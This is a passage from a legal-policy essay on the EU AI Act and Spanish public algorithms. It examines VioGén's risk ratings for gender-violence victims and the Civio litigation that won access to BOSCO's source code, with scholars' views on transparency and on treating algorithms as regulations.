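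His last objection is that a European company may sell systems abroad that are illegal in the EU, even to governments that do not respect human rights, which he finds paradoxical. Yet in his English chapter on social scoring and its Spanish version, *La prohibición de sistemas de inteligencia artificial que evalúan y clasifican* (Presno Linera, 2025), he writes that companies may *not* export banned systems. His later view, that they may, fits the Act better, because the ban on marketing concerns the EU market. He consulted the chapter's online sources in early 2024, so he may not have updated it.

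Mario Hernández Ramos makes a more basic criticism in the survey. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and it based the Act on its powers over the internal market and data protection. He argues that a law with this basis cannot deal fully with AI's effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law. He also finds the Act cumbersome because it combines protecting rights with certifying products. He therefore thinks Europe needs the Convention as well.

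Francisco Balaguer sees the link with the market as a strength. He argues that global companies now affect people's rights mainly when people act as consumers, so whoever regulates the market can control those companies. García del Blanco defended the Act in similar terms in Oviedo, saying that it treats AI as a product but ultimately aims to protect people. Cotino Hueso also considers the Act a notable advance, despite its origins in product safety. He worries that its paperwork will discourage innovation, whereas Presno Linera fears that legislators gave innovation too much weight.

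Balaguer is right that market law gives the EU real power over companies, and a law based on principles alone would have been much easier to ignore. But the Act is better at preventing harm than at helping people who have already suffered it, because most of its duties concern what a provider or deployer must do before and during the use of a system. Ana Aba Catoira notes that, unlike EU data protection law, the Act does not focus on the people affected or give them their own set of guarantees. García del Blanco rightly points out that it does give citizens new rights to information and to a reasonable explanation. Presno Linera is also right that it creates no new *fundamental* rights, since these rights rest on ordinary EU legislation.

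### Dates and the Spanish bill

The bans took effect in February 2025. Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* reports that member states had until August to choose regulators to enforce them. Under the 2024 text, the duties on general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025 and those on most high-risk systems from August 2026, with a further year for AI built into regulated products.

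In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for the listed purposes and August 2028 for products, so the 2024 dates are no longer a safe guide to when those duties apply. The proposal rather supports a complaint Presno Linera had made six months earlier. He said it was unclear which version of the Act would be in force in the coming years, because technology was moving so fast and some provisions would not apply until 2030.

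Each member state must adopt its own rules on penalties for breaches of the Act. The Spanish government approved a preliminary draft of a law on the good use and governance of AI on 11 March 2025, and *¿Regular para innovar?* (Suarez Puga, 2026) cites the cabinet's decisions of that day. A preliminary draft must return to the cabinet before it goes to parliament, and there is no firm evidence that parliament has passed this one. It is unknown what "El derecho y sus circunstancias" has published about the bill or the postponement.

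## Spanish public algorithms and the courts

VioGén and BOSCO are good tests of the rights-based view because the AI Act probably covers neither, so any protection has to come from the Constitution and from other Spanish and European law. Presno Linera has written two articles on VioGén, but no post about either program has been found on "El derecho y sus circunstancias". The long commentary on BOSCO on the RETINA-DER site is by another researcher, Jesús Tahirí Moreno.

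### From questionnaire to police protection

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007. When a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner, an officer interviews her, checks the man's record and fills in a standard questionnaire. It covers the violence she reports, including any threats, weapons and injuries, the man's past behaviour, and her circumstances. The questions are public, and the *Adversarial Audit of the VioGén System* (2024), by Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms from outside, reprints a version called VPR5.0.

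The program weighs the answers and assigns a level of risk. Until 2025 the five levels were "not appreciated", low, medium, high and extreme. In 2019 the ministry added a second scale, which estimates the danger that the man will kill the woman.

Each level has its own protective measures, which Martínez Garay lists in an annex to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*. At a low level, police may do little more than give the woman a contact number and call her occasionally. At the extreme level, they guard her continuously. They repeat the assessment later because the danger can change quickly.

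Under the protocol in force before 2025, an officer could raise the risk level VioGén assigned but not lower it. Suppose Elena reports that her former husband has threatened her. She has no injuries, he has no record, and VioGén rates the risk as low. Her sister then tells the officer that the former husband has started waiting outside Elena's workplace, so the officer raises the level to medium and Elena gets closer protection. If VioGén had rated the risk as medium, the officer could not have lowered it, even if the complaint seemed exaggerated.

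This rule errs on the side of protecting women, but it only works if officers are willing to disagree with the program. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), the ministry's manual for the earlier version, presents the estimate as an aid to the officer's decision, not proof of the facts reported. But Sanz Gallardo argues in *AI that suggests solutions* that recommendations from the new version, VioGén 2, can become binding in practice even though the law leaves the decision to a person. If something goes wrong, officers can cite the program's result if they accepted it but have to justify overriding it.

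The officer can also distort the result before the program calculates anything. Farías Pereira examines how stereotypes about victims of gender violence affect the information that police collect. If an officer expects a "real" victim to be frightened and consistent, he or she may record milder answers on the form for a woman who is angry or confused. The program would then underestimate her risk even if it processed those answers correctly.

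### How often VioGén is wrong

According to Morondo Taramundi, the public became alarmed about VioGén after learning that many women killed by their partners had been rated medium or low risk. This is a serious finding, but it does not measure the system's accuracy. If police rate most women medium or low risk, many of the killings will fall in those groups even when the ratings are good. A better measure is how often women at each risk level are attacked again.

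Even that measure is hard to interpret, because police protect the women with the highest ratings most closely. If this protection prevents an attack, the woman's high rating will look like a false alarm.

Martínez, García and colleagues complain in *Policía predictiva* that researchers outside the ministry have little data on how the VioGén algorithm performs. They think better data could reveal whether it works less well for particular groups of women, and could also guide policy on housing, health care and immigration. Without such data, they warn, VioGén may reinforce discrimination that nobody outside the ministry can detect.

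Martínez and colleagues also argue that the system's error rates can be acceptable for giving a woman more police protection but not for keeping a man in jail before trial. As an invented example, suppose police assess 1,000 women, 100 of whom will be attacked again if nobody intervenes. The program rates 350 women as high risk, including 80 of those 100. It identifies most of the women in danger, but 270 of its 350 warnings are false.

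This may be acceptable when the score is used for protection. The police spend time on 270 women who did not need it, and 80 who did are safer. But the score is far too weak to justify jail. If judges jailed all 350 men because of it, 270 would lose their liberty over attacks they were never going to commit. Twenty women in danger would still have a low rating, which is why an officer's power to raise the level matters so much.

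### Presno Linera on VioGén

Presno Linera's first article on VioGén, "Predictive policing and the prevention of gender violence", appeared in 2023 in *IDP*, a law and politics journal of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. Introducing the issue in *Digitalización y algoritmización de la justicia*, the criminal lawyer Miró-Llinares (2023) describes the article as an account and critical analysis of the tool. He adds that VioGén assesses the risk of violence without using AI algorithms. Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia published the second article in 2024, for readers who may have to decide how much weight to give a VioGén rating.

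Presno Linera demands an organic law where AI affects the basic safeguards of a fundamental right, which creates a problem for VioGén. VioGén may not be AI, but his reasoning hardly depends on the technique, since the system's ratings influence how the state protects a woman's life. Yet the present protocol comes from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the part of the Interior Ministry responsible for the police. Its head signed Instruction 1/2025 on 15 January 2025, and a successor could replace it by signing a new one.

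Putting the whole protocol into an organic law would be a mistake. Parliament is in no position to decide how many points a threat with a knife should add, and with the protocol in an organic law, the ministry would have had to wait for a new majority vote before introducing the scale for lethal risk in 2019. A statute could settle who may use the ratings and for what purpose, whether officers may depart from them, and what the ministry must publish about errors, while leaving the ministry free to improve the formula.

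His suggested ban on relying solely on automated processing would do less in the case of VioGén, because an officer is involved at every stage and the police formally never rely on the program alone. If Sanz Gallardo is right about how recommendations work in practice, a ban based only on whether a person took part would not address the problem. A court would have to ask what the officer actually examined and whether the officer could realistically have disagreed.

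### Civio's seven-year dispute over BOSCO

BOSCO is a simpler program, and the dispute over it lasted seven years. The Ministry for Ecological Transition owns the software. The electricity companies formally grant or refuse the discount, but they follow BOSCO's result.

Tahirí Moreno (2025) recounts in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública* that faults in the program's configuration led to refusals for thousands of vulnerable people who qualified. They could not respond before the refusal and could only complain to the consumer services afterwards.

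In 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry for information about BOSCO, including its source code. The ministry did not answer, which the law treats as a refusal. Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the state body that reviews such refusals. The Council ordered the ministry to release some information on how the program worked, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code.

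Civio went to court and lost twice. In December 2021 the first judge held that releasing the code would expose weaknesses in BOSCO and in the other government databases it connects to. The National High Court upheld the ruling in April 2024. It also relied on intellectual property, and faulted Civio for not disproving official reports on the security risk. The ministry's evidence included a report from the National Cryptologic Centre, which works on the security of government systems. Civio therefore had to show that the secret code was safe to release without being able to read it.

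The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025, in judgment 1119/2025. It held, contrary to the government's position, that programs used by public authorities are public information under Spain's transparency law. The law still lets authorities refuse a request in order to protect certain interests, but they must weigh those interests against the value of disclosure.

The Court gave more weight to Civio's interest in checking whether the program worked than to intellectual property, partly because the state owned BOSCO. The balance may be different where a private company owns the code, but Tahirí Moreno points out that the Court allowed for access under conditions that prevent unauthorised use or disclosure. Without such access, a ministry could avoid scrutiny by buying its software.

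The Court took the security argument seriously but did not treat it as decisive. Any release of code increases the risk of an attack to some extent, so if that were enough to justify secrecy, authorities would never have to release any. BOSCO's source code contained no personal data, although the judges accepted that hackers might use it to reach data stored elsewhere. They weighed this risk against the benefits of letting independent experts find faults, and reasoned that a ministry expecting outside scrutiny would take more care. They found the government's remaining objections baseless.

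Civio's case was stronger because the BOSCO program decided without human involvement and gave no reasons for refusing an applicant. The Court held that authorities must explain in a comprehensible way how algorithms work when they affect citizens, so that people can understand and scrutinise public decisions.

This reasoning partly supports Presno Linera. The Court cited a 2004 Constitutional Court judgment under which constitutional rights must also protect people against the dangers of an advanced technological society. He uses the same idea to argue that Spain can manage without new neurorights. But the main constitutional basis was article 105(b), on access to administrative files, which is not among the rights that *amparo* protects. Civio won under an ordinary transparency law, which the Court interpreted in light of the Constitution.

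### After the judgment

Wisner Glusko (2025) explains in *El impacto del Caso Bosco* that the judgment obliged the state to give Civio the source code. It is unclear whether the ministry has fully complied. The judgment did not by itself change how the program treated applicants, and in October 2025 Tahirí Moreno wrote that refusals were still going out without an official checking them or hearing the applicant first.

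The Spanish Data Protection Agency had by then also sanctioned the ministry over BOSCO. It found that the ministry had not guaranteed applicants human intervention, had not assessed the program's impact on data protection and had not told people that the decisions were automated. Presno Linera favours assessments in advance, but a binding European rule already required one here and the ministry ignored it, so enforcement was lacking.

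### Whether applicants need the code

Tahirí Moreno welcomes the judgment but thinks the Court made a basic factual mistake. The judges believed that nobody could check whether BOSCO applied the law correctly without seeing its code. He replies that the conditions for the discount are fixed and leave no room for discretion, so an applicant who proves she meets them has shown the program got it wrong. He cites Alejandro Huergo Lora, the Oviedo professor who argues against alarmism about AI, as taking the same view.

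Tahirí Moreno thinks BOSCO's real failure was that it refused people without giving reasons and without a human check. Spanish administrative law already requires authorities to give reasons for unfavourable decisions, and giving a foundation the code does not fulfil that duty to the person refused. Quintana (2026) also treats giving reasons as a substantive requirement for automated decisions.

Tahirí Moreno is right about the individual applicant. Suppose Rosa, a widow who meets every condition, is refused. A thousand pages of code would be useless to her, but she could correct the error within days if she learned from a letter that BOSCO had counted an income she doesn't have. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, when it held in a case about automated credit assessment that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used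 on their data.

He is less convincing about the public. Rosa can show that BOSCO was wrong about her, but she cannot know that it refuses every widow in her position. Many people who receive an official refusal assume it is correct and don't complain. An expert who reads the code can find the faulty line and estimate how many people it affects. Running invented applications through the program might reveal the same fault, but the ministry would have to allow that too. Individual explanations and outside scrutiny catch different errors, so there is little reason to choose only one.

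### Public algorithms as regulations

Andrés Boix Palop, an administrative lawyer at the University of Valencia, wants more than access on request. He argued in 2020 that when a public authority uses a program to make decisions, the code functions as a regulation, a general rule that the executive issues under a statute. The code fixes in advance how the authority will treat everyone in a given situation, and it leaves officials and citizens no more choice than a written rule would. In his view, it should therefore carry the same guarantees as a regulation, including publication, review by the courts and a formal procedure before adoption. *De McDonald's a Google y de Google a la inteligencia artificial*, a text on his university page, discusses BOSCO under the heading of "the inadmissibility of secret law".

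Under the transparency law, Civio had to know that BOSCO existed, ask for the code and litigate for seven years over one program. If the code had been a regulation, the ministry would have had to publish it before using it to refuse anyone, and Rosa's lawyer could have challenged the faulty line as an unlawful rule.

The Supreme Court did not accept this classification. According to Tahirí Moreno, it treated computer systems as instruments that copyright can protect, not as regulations or administrative decisions. He thinks this appears to end a debate that several Spanish administrative lawyers had joined.

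The Court's position is reasonable for BOSCO, because statutes and regulations already set the conditions for the discount and the program is supposed only to apply them. When it departs from them, a judge can correct the error by applying the law. Requiring formal approval of each software update would also delay fixes for applicants who were wrongly refused.

Boix Palop's argument is much stronger for VioGén. No statute determines how much a threat or a previous conviction should add to a woman's risk, so the formula sets those weights for everyone the police assess. If the weights are poor, a judge has no underlying rule by which to correct them. It would make sense to require publication and expert consultation for such formulas, and to keep only the ordinary duties of explanation and access for programs that just apply fixed conditions.

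No source shows which remedy Presno Linera prefers. In 2022 he called for binding rules that included transparency of algorithms and appeals against AI decisions, and either remedy could provide these. He and Meuwese also called for national action on programs outside the AI Act, but that call does not indicate a preference either.

Tahirí Moreno mentions that Galicia, Valencia and Extremadura already have laws on informing the public about the automated systems their administrations use. The Supreme Court has yet to decide another case, which it accepted the day before the BOSCO judgment. In that case, the Transparency Council is seeking the source code of a program that the Madrid regional government uses to draw lots for the panels that select civil servants. The code matters more here than it did for BOSCO, because a candidate cannot tell from the names drawn whether the draw was fair.
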